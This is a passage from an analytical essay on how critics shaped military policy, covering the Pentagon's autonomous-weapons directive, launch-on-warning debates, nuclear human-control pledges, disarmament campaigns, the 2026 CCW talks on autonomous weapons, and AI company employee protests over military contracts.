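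3. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development. In the 2012 version these were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time its commander intended or else stop or ask for instructions.
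4. Testers try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts to it.
5. Senior officials review it again before troops receive it. They look for adequate training, controls that an operator can understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. Military lawyers review it before development and again before fielding.

Frank Kendall, who as the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer would have been one of the reviewers, told Scharre for his book *Army of None* (2018) that nothing close to a lethal autonomous weapon had come to him for review. So in its first years, the directive required at most some paperwork from the services. It also protected them, because officials could answer critics by pointing to a written policy.

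It is hard to judge how much Scharre himself shaped the text, because a working group has to satisfy every office that must approve its draft, and much of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from him. But he did write the draft, and the text fits his later writing, in which he treats autonomy as a risk to manage and doubts that a blanket ban would work.

In January 2023 the Pentagon issued a revised version of its directive on autonomous weapons, prepared under Michael Horowitz. It kept the basic test of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the double review. It added the department's ethical principles for AI, set up a permanent working group to help weapons through the review process, and clarified when a change to an existing weapon requires a new review. It also widened the exemptions slightly, so that supervised systems could, without senior approval, defend uncrewed vehicles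 against attacks by other equipment. The reviewers' titles changed to match a reorganised department, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman as a reviewer. The changes were modest and did not move the Pentagon towards a ban. Three years later Trump ordered another rewrite.

### The case for launching on warning

Defenders of launch-on-warning started from the fact that missile silos cannot move. By the 1970s American planners expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough to destroy most of the Minuteman force in a single strike. Each of the largest Soviet missiles could carry several warheads, so an attacker could use a few missiles to destroy many. Bombers and submarines would survive, but submarine missiles were not then accurate enough to destroy hardened military targets. A president who had waited out the attack might therefore have to choose between giving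 in and striking Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones.

An attack on the Minuteman silos would make much less sense if Soviet planners believed the missiles might launch before the warheads landed. They would use up part of their own force on empty silos and then face the missiles they had meant to destroy. Harold Brown found this tactically useful, though he admitted that it was not a "sure tactic". Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, thought it might even limit a war. According to the National Security Archive, he suggested that a president could answer a Soviet strike with 200 to 300 missiles aimed at military targets away from cities, which would be harder after losing most of the force.

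The threat of a quick nuclear launch could work without being certain. At a White House meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would carry it out. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was no disadvantage to appear irrational to the Soviets on this point. Analysts at RAND had similarly recommended that year that the United States be able to launch quickly, so that no enemy would dare assume it couldn't, but they advised against announcing this as policy because the public would find it dangerous. The president would still decide whether to use the option. Brown favoured the capability without committing to a doctrine.

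Defenders of keeping missiles on alert also argue that if both sides took them off, each would rush to make its missiles ready again in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. They say a constant posture also avoids changes that the other side could misread.

These arguments are consistent, but they depend on the silos being worth saving. The same RAND analysts concluded that the survival of land-based missiles was not important enough to require a decision to launch under attack. As von Hippel points out, submarines at sea could still devastate the attacker, so a Soviet planner who destroyed every silo would have gained little. The reply that submarine missiles were too inaccurate became much weaker after 1990, when the Navy began to field the far more accurate Trident II. The benefit of launch-on-warning also comes from what an adversary believes. Leaders who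 wanted only that uncertainty still had to accept the danger of having American crews and computers actually prepared to launch, because an unrehearsed bluff might not have fooled anyone.

### The insiders who objected

Worries about false alarms were common inside government long before the option of launching on warning entered the war plan. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on Nixon's National Security Council staff, reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Paul Nitze, a hardliner on most Soviet questions, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he thought the vulnerability of American missiles might force the country into it.

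In 1978 analysts in Brown's department weighed the idea as a way of protecting the missiles. They accepted that it might strengthen deterrence, but did not consider it a substitute for less vulnerable missiles. They wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do ...". Brown still went ahead with the option, on the understanding that it was an interim measure.

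In a memorandum of autumn 1979, William Odom criticized the version that had just entered the war plan. He argued that the warning system was not good enough to show that the missiles were under attack. He also objected to the targets, which were mostly Soviet silos that would already be empty, along with some conventional military sites. He thought hitting them would achieve little and might provoke a major response. If the president ordered a larger attack minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the second wave's warheads, an effect planners call fratricide.

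Odom's last two points were practical criticisms that even a planner who believed in deterrence could have accepted. He wanted Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to ask Brown to withdraw the option. The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski, in which case Brown never saw it.

In October 1981 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 13, which forbade relying on launch-on-warning "irrevocably" but left Moscow uncertain. Critics could read it as a concession because it seemed to rule out firing missiles on warning, though it told the military to be ready to send up bombers, which a president can call back. But the launch-under-attack option, which the Joint Chiefs considered the same as launch-on-warning, stayed in the war plan. During the 1980s planners expanded the option from Minuteman missiles alone to include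 bombers and submarines. The Strategic Air Command had persuaded Brown that the war plan's goals required all three.

Bruce Blair argued that the written policy mattered less than what crews and commanders rehearsed. His experience on a Minuteman crew helped him catch errors in other people's figures. A 1970s study by the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas estimated that a crew needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out a launch order. Blair said it took three at most. The difference matters because the less time crews need, the later a president could still be asked to launch.

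*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the steps from a reported attack to a nuclear launch. When sensors report an attack, officers set up an emergency conference with the president. The head of Strategic Command may have as little as 30 seconds to explain the options, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. Planners call this pressure "jamming" the president. The Pentagon's war room then checks the president's identity by code and sends out an order shorter than a tweet. Up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the decision.

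Officials answered Blair by citing formal policy. In 2007 Christina Rocca, an American ambassador, disputed the claim that US forces were on hair-trigger alert. Blair replied that warning and command systems were still built for a quick launch, and that leaders would be "going to war by checklist". Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, doubted that the phrase "hair trigger" was helpful, but thought Blair was right to worry about how commanders would perform under that pressure. He also thought that the system tended towards launch-on-warning in practice, whatever the policy was.

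Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, proposed a series of steps. The quickest were to flip a safety switch inside each silo that cuts the missile off from outside launch signals, and to leave certain electronic parts off the missile tubes of submarines going on patrol. These would add about a day to the time needed to ready most of the force. Later steps would move the warheads away from the missiles, adding days or weeks. Blair answered the fear of a re-alerting race by arguing that existing forces would already race to higher readiness in a crisis, whereas a dispersed reserve that could survive a surprise attack would give neither side a reason to hurry. He admitted that the most ambitious version, with all warheads in a few depots, could be dangerous, because a handful of hidden weapons might then destroy the whole stockpile.

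After Blair, von Hippel and Harold Feiveson published a *Scientific American* article on nuclear launch in 1997, General Eugene Habiger, the head of Strategic Command, invited them to his headquarters for two days of debate. Their escort, a former submarine commander, told them that if he ever received a launch order, he would first raise an antenna to check whether baseball games were still on the air. When Habiger heard about this, he had the officer stand at attention and answer again, and the officer said he would launch.

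General Lee Butler had held Habiger's job a few years earlier, and von Hippel reports that Butler admired Blair and helped him as far as secrecy allowed. After he retired, Butler told the writer Jonathan Schell that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that commanders had never accepted this. He said they had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first warhead arrived. This confirmed what Blair had said from the bottom of the organisation. Butler had held its highest post, so his testimony is hard to dismiss as ignorance or a grudge, but by then he no longer had the authority to change the system.

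Presidents did have that authority. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but Blair (2014) pointed out in *Mad Fiction* that this did not add a second to the time needed to launch. According to Blair, George W. Bush complained that the deadline would not even give him time to get off the toilet. Obama went further and told the Pentagon to rely less on launch-on-warning and find ways to give the president more time to decide. But his 2013 guidance kept launch-on-warning as an option, and Blair reported in 2018 that exercises still put presidents under the same pressure.

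### Keeping a human in the loop

Software that sorts sensor data quickly might give a president a few more minutes to decide on a launch, but some fear that a machine will end up making the decision. In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence specialists, argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that the United States should consider an automated system that could order retaliation. Within weeks Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he strongly favoured military AI but was hesitant about using it in nuclear command and control.

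The idea of a formal pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control came mostly from people who had worked in government or were advising it. In January 2021 Horowitz and Scharre, both then outside government, suggested that nuclear states make such a pledge. Two months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that Washington publicly affirm that only humans could authorise a nuclear launch, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led the commission, which Congress had created.

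Britain included a similar commitment in its defence AI strategy in June 2022, and that summer the United States, Britain and France made a joint one. In its *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The commission's earlier proposal closely resembles this pledge, but the commission described human authorisation as existing policy. Its advice is therefore probably a better explanation for Washington's public promise than for the view behind it.

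American officials next tried to get the other nuclear powers to join. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement with the United States, but it was narrower than the American pledge because it did not mention the information a leader would use to decide. The Lima statement would still be satisfied if an AI system interpreted every radar signal and recommended a response, and a president approved it with a minute to spare. Neither government proposed a way to verify compliance.

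In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of using AI in nuclear command. The resolution called on nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies that keep such systems under human control. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control, so its vote suggests that it objected to letting other states set the terms.

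Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should always keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear launch. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, so the two sides have not committed to a common definition of "involved" or to any inspection. The sentence from Lima remains the clearest joint text on nuclear launch.

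### Why officials took some advice and not the rest

How much each measure would have hindered the military's mission explains most of the pattern. Wiesner could promise commanders that a lock need not slow them down, and Scharre's directive did not block any weapon they were ready to build. The pledge on nuclear launch prohibited something the Pentagon said it did not intend to do. Giving up launch-on-warning, however, would have removed an option that the war plan relied on to destroy its most urgent targets.

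The same president moved quickly to put locks on the weapons in Europe but put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, whose value lay in its speed. This suggests that the locks' military drawbacks influenced his decisions, but it doesn't prove it. Another possible reason is that the people who might misuse a weapon in Europe were often foreign soldiers, whom Congress and the White House suspected much more readily than American crews.

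Results also depended on who would have to carry out the change. The Atomic Energy Commission built the European locks and did not answer to the Joint Chiefs, so their objections could slow the programme but not stop it. Holifield's committee had its own legal authority to press the matter. Scharre's office was responsible for the policy he was writing. Odom had no department behind him, and the organisation that would have had to remove the option wanted to enlarge it. Obama gave an order, but the department that received it preferred the existing posture. The Strategic Air Command could defeat the Minuteman locks because it controlled their codes.

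How much a change would weaken a mission is hard to separate from who owns the forces, since few offices volunteer for a change that hurts their own mission. The end of the Cold War offers a partial check. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, along with the land-based missiles due for retirement under the START arms treaty, including 450 Minuteman IIs. The other land-based missiles stayed ready to launch. The Air Force owned all of these forces, so ownership cannot explain the difference, but the effect on the mission can. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and crews could put them back on alert in a crisis, and the older missiles were already due for retirement. Planners thought the remaining missiles had to launch within minutes or be lost.

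Accidents explain these policy decisions less than one might expect. Kennedy ordered the locks after an inspection and during tension over Berlin, but no one had stolen or misused a weapon. The Patriot shootdowns happened nine years before the Pentagon's directive. On 9 November 1979, only weeks after Odom had written that the warning system could not be trusted, computers at the North American air defence headquarters falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites, which had detected no launches, and called off the alarm. Odom's supporters could cite the incident as proof that he was right, but defenders of launch-on-warning could cite it as proof that the checks worked, and the option stayed in the war plan.

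## Mass campaigns, treaties and the states that can block them

Officials who ignore a colleague's memorandum may still have to answer to voters or other governments. Outside critics have used both kinds of pressure by rallying citizens behind a demand and states behind a treaty. What this support can achieve depends on the voting rule. A majority can pass a resolution in the House of Representatives or start treaty talks through the UN General Assembly, but under the CCW's consensus rule, one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

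### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each side would keep its existing weapons. People could understand the proposal without knowing anything about warheads, and it did not require the United States to disarm alone.

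The freeze campaign grew through local votes, starting with three districts in western Massachusetts in November 1980. On 12 June 1982, between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York, probably the largest political demonstration in US history until then. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. Opponents argued that nobody could verify a halt to production, but the freeze's supporters included William Colby, a former CIA director, who had more credibility on verification than campaigners did.

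The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. The Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a new version by 278 to 149. The resolution was not binding, and an amendment would have let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate voted 58 to 40 in October to set the freeze aside.

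Reagan never accepted a freeze, which he thought would lock in Soviet advantages, but historians disagree about whether protest changed his wider policy. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed an administration hostile to arms control into negotiating. Part of his evidence is that Reagan began to declare in April 1982, as the movement was peaking, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner also relies on officials' recollections that the White House saw the freeze as a serious threat to its weapons programme.

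Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, makes a narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). He thinks protest can help get a government to negotiate by threatening its chances of re-election, by changing the balance in Congress, or by supplying ideas that officials take up. The MX vote fits the second route. Moderate Democrats who had supported the freeze didn't want to look weak on defence, so they agreed to fund the missile if Reagan made more flexible offers in the strategic arms talks. He promised this in letters to members of Congress in May 1983 and changed the American position that year.

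Other historians credit Reagan himself. Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the movement existed, and saw the arms build-up as the way to make Moscow bargain. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the change in his Soviet policy to the months before January 1984, and attributes it mainly to his alarm at how close the two sides had come to war. Defenders of the build-up add that the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles traded away American missiles that protesters had tried to keep out of Europe.

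The timing weakens the strongest version of Wittner's claim. Reagan proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, when the American movement was still small, although European protests were already very large. The treaty came six years later, after the freeze campaign had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. In 1982 and 1983, it is easier to see the movement's influence on how soon strategic talks opened and on what Congress demanded in return for the MX missile.

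### A treaty that the nuclear states could not stop

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in Australia in 2007, focused on governments without nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on how a nuclear explosion affects people and the hospitals that would have to treat them. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, credit ICAN with reviving that evidence and building a coalition of campaign groups, academics, elder statesmen and non-nuclear states.

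The campaign also needed a forum without a veto. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the usual place to draft such treaties, works by consensus and had produced no treaty since the 1990s. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations under its own rules, which allow decisions by vote, so the nuclear-armed states could boycott the talks but not prevent them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans making, possessing and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by late 2025.

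None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed the treaty. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to ever join. They argued that the treaty ignored the threats that make deterrence necessary, would not eliminate a single weapon, and might undermine the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Allies that rely on American nuclear protection also stayed out, after the United States had urged NATO members to oppose the negotiations.

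Supporters hoped that a legal ban would stigmatise nuclear weapons over decades and make banks and people in allied countries uneasy about them, though they never expected quick signatures. That may still happen, but it is hard to find any effect on an arsenal so far, and no state had nuclear weapons when it accepted the treaty's obligations.

### The generals' letter on landmines

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for generations, and most officers considered them legal and useful. Campaigners could show the harm to civilians with photographs of amputees, but commanders could still say that mines protected soldiers. Campaigners therefore also argued that mines had little military value. The Red Cross commissioned a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden, to study the use of mines in past wars. He concluded that they had rarely made much difference, and serving and retired officers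 from many countries endorsed his conclusion.

The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, a founding member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recruited more senior figures. On 3 April 1996 it published a full-page open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times*, signed by 15 retired generals and admirals. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, and David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They told Clinton that American forces had enough other weapons to manage without anti-personnel mines, and that a ban would be humane and militarily responsible. Retired officers risked little by signing, so their signatures were weak evidence of commitment. The letter was valuable because the dispute was about what an army needs, and the signatories were experts on that.

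On 16 May Clinton announced that the United States would stop using mines that stay live indefinitely, except in Korea, and would seek a worldwide ban. The country kept mines that destroy themselves after a set time. The letter can't have started this change, since Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of mines in 1994 and the Pentagon was already reviewing its policy when the letter appeared. But the letter probably made the announcement safer for a president with no military record of his own.

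The letter had less influence on Clinton than the serving Joint Chiefs, who wanted exceptions for Korea and for the mines that American forces pack around anti-tank mines. Other governments refused both exceptions, and in September 1997 Clinton declined to sign the treaty.

The treaty went ahead without the United States because the treaty's supporters had left the CCW. A CCW review conference had agreed only to tighten its restrictions on mines, so Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched separate talks in 1996. According to Rosert and Sauer, only states that endorsed a ban had full voting rights in this Ottawa process, and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute. Other participants, including the campaigners, were observers. China, India and Russia stayed away. The negotiations took 14 months.

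Rosert and Sauer judged in 2020 that the Mine Ban Treaty had almost completely ended the production, trade and use of anti-personnel mines, and that it influenced even states outside it. The United States followed most of its terms for years without joining. Restraint on mines has weakened since 2020. Russia has laid them on a large scale in Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty, citing the Russian threat.

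### Landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, asked whether the campaign against autonomous weapons could repeat such successes. They compared it with the landmine campaign and the campaign behind the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, the only outright weapons ban that states have negotiated inside the CCW. They examined how each campaign presented the issue, whom it mobilised and which institution it chose.

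| Factor | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots" is catchy but sounds futuristic |
| Basis in the laws of war | Ban on unnecessary suffering | Duty to spare civilians | Disputed, because some uses could be lawful |
| What the weapon is | A recognisable device with one typical injury | A recognisable device with one typical injury | A function that engineers can add to almost any weapon |
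| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada and Belgium, among others | No leading state, and 30 supporters of a ban |
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Ottawa process, by two-thirds vote if needed | CCW, by consensus |

The campaigns mobilised similar people. According to Rosert and Sauer, the weaknesses lay in the message and the forum. If campaigners say that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, better software may prove them wrong. Rosert and Sauer recommended arguing that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, which would be true even if the machine were accurate. They also wanted a treaty to require human control, because a ban needs a clear line between forbidden and permitted weapons, which is hard to draw when autonomy varies by degree and by task. Sauer sympathises with the campaign and belongs to ICRAC, the committee of experts that first called for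 arms control for robots.

Both of their comparison cases were successes, and Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method can't rank the factors by importance. Later events help somewhat with the ranking. By October 2026 seven governments were leading the effort, and far more than 30 states supported it. The campaign had taken up the issue of human control, and reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine had made the danger seem less futuristic. Several of the weaknesses had therefore shrunk, but there was still no treaty.

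The laser ban succeeded under consensus because the states most able to block it gave up little by accepting it. The Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to persuade governments privately, and the United States moved from opposing a ban to leading the effort for one. The United States then got the narrower text it wanted, which covered only weapons designed to blind people permanently and left out accidental injuries from other lasers.

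### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed a set of possible treaty elements in September 2026. According to Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a binding protocol, a treaty annexed to the convention. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, instead proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. Løvold's article appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

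On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly voted on a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". It passed with 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states in support of binding rules. The resolution drew more support partly because an "instrument" can be a political declaration with no legal force.

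The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia did block the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal that week. The delegates then rewrote it, mostly in private, until early on Saturday. Løvold describes the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

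| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
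| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" meant the outcome might not be legally binding. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" removed the commitment to bargain over obligations and left the experts with a text to draft. The majority accepted "instrument" to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. It accepted "elaborate" after Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations.

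The 2:00 draft was close to what 163 states had endorsed three weeks earlier, and it left the legal status open, so Russia could have accepted it without accepting a treaty. Its refusal suggests that it wanted to avoid any formal bargaining. The American role is less clear. Løvold describes both countries chipping away at the text, but the only objections to specific words he reports from the last night were Russia's. American diplomats may not have needed to object if they expected Russia to. These details come from an advocate's account of a closed meeting, though The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also named Russia among the countries dragging their feet.

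The conference adopted the "elaborate" text on Saturday 21 November. The experts have until 2028 to finish a draft and recommend whether it should be binding. Each later step will also need consensus.

Officials and campaigners disagreed about how bad this was. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador presiding, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni's view has some merit, because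 the group now has a drafting task and an end date, but the new text does not commit anyone to the legal rules that the majority wanted.

### The case against a treaty and the case for one

According to Jurist, Russia argued in Geneva that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper asking states to balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Opponents of a treaty can reasonably argue that existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a commander who launches a machine that can't comply is already breaking the law. Autonomous weapons may also be more precise than tired soldiers, and they keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. A treaty written before anyone knows how well they perform might forbid the safer option, while voluntary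 norms would let governments adjust their rules as they learn.

Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Those laws rest on the assumption that a person judges whether an attack would cause too much harm to civilians, and they contain no rule on how much of that judgment a commander may hand over to software. Lawyers also disagree about who would be responsible for a machine's mistake. Supporters of a treaty also fear an arms race and don't trust voluntary rules to restrain a country that thinks it is losing a war.

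Rosert and Sauer concede a good deal to the opponents, including that armies could use some autonomous weapons lawfully and that technical progress might make them comply with the law better than remotely operated ones. This weakens the case for a complete ban. It weakens the case for requiring human control much less, because such a rule would settle a question that existing law leaves open. The Russian position is also hard to reconcile with the Friday draft. If existing law is adequate, a text that mainly wrote it down should not have been very threatening. A government might still fear that negotiations would go further, since the draft also allowed for new rules "where appropriate".

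### Whether to leave Geneva

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, responded to the November result by urging frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). The obvious candidate is the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members to the CCW's 128 and showed with the nuclear ban that it can start treaty negotiations over the objections of the great powers. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that set up consultations in New York the following year.

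Support is broader than it was when Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW. They thought a campaign needs about a third of all states, including some influential ones, before a new norm spreads by itself. In the October vote, 163 states were in favour, well over a third, although some would probably drop out if they had to sign something binding. Norway took cluster munitions out of the CCW after only 25 states had backed a declaration against them, and still got a treaty.

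A treaty made outside the CCW would bind only the states that joined it, and so would a new CCW protocol, because governments accept each protocol separately. The United States and Russia could therefore let a protocol pass and decline to join it. Their resistance suggests that they expect a treaty to stigmatise their weapons even if they don't join, and the history of landmines gives them some reason to expect this.

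Autonomous weapons may turn out to be more like nuclear weapons in this respect. The generals could tell Clinton that American forces would manage without mines, and the evidence from past wars supported them. The campaign against autonomous weapons has recruited thousands of AI researchers, who can testify about the software but not about whether an army could do without it. Ukraine and Russia are fighting a drone war in which jamming gives an advantage to weapons that need no radio link. A treaty without the main military powers might therefore fail to bind the most active developers and give them an excuse to neglect the talks in Geneva.

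Rosert and Sauer proposed keeping the talks in the CCW but changing how it makes decisions. They point out that consensus is a tradition in Geneva and not strictly required by the convention, so its members could vote. This would remove the major powers' veto while keeping the talks in a forum they belong to. It would probably provoke a walkout, since Russia has fought over procedural matters as small as who may speak. States that want to move the talks elsewhere would have to persuade governments that have just agreed to two more years in Geneva to vote for a rival forum, because the October resolution was a request for the CCW itself to negotiate.

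## AI company employees who act together

Treaty campaigns need the support of many governments. Employees of an AI company can get results with far fewer people, because the company depends on their work and officials want to know what they know. Staff can put pressure on their employer by withholding their work, so that it loses money and skilled people. They can also testify together in public, usually to ask the government for something, and so show officials how people close to a technology see it.

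### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, because its analysts could not watch all of it. Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review.

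On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. That October Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

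The staff very probably caused the Maven decision. Their letter came two months before it, and internal emails obtained by journalists show that managers had expected the work to grow. Greene reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, says more cautiously that the objections contributed to the decision. Google also had little money at stake. Greene valued the contract at $9 million, and losing a few sought-after AI researchers could have cost the company more than that. The protest did not end the Pentagon's drone work, which Amazon and Microsoft took over.

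Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company reissued its principles without the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague said in explanation that competition for leadership in AI had grown and that democracies should lead its development. The employees who had won the pledge could not enforce it, because no law or contract obliged Google to keep it.

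In April 2026 Google was negotiating to put its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked CEO Sundar Pichai in a letter to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains their argument that Google could not see how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet, so trust would be the only safeguard against mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The employees published the letter on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

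Google staff had less power than in 2018. A source told Fortune (2026) that Google learned from Maven to crack down on internal communication and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The letter eventually had around 1,000 signatures, but Google had more than twice as many employees as in 2018. By April 2026, refusing would also have risked angering the government, as Anthropic's refusal just had.

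Staff can reverse a company's decision if nearly all of them threaten to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees said they would move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees were defending their chief executive and the value of their shares, and they had the support of Microsoft, the company's largest investor. No protest over safety or military work has involved nearly as large a share of a company's staff.

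### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's leadership itself refused to allow some government uses of its AI model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

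Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reasons based on inside knowledge. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for how AI could expand surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

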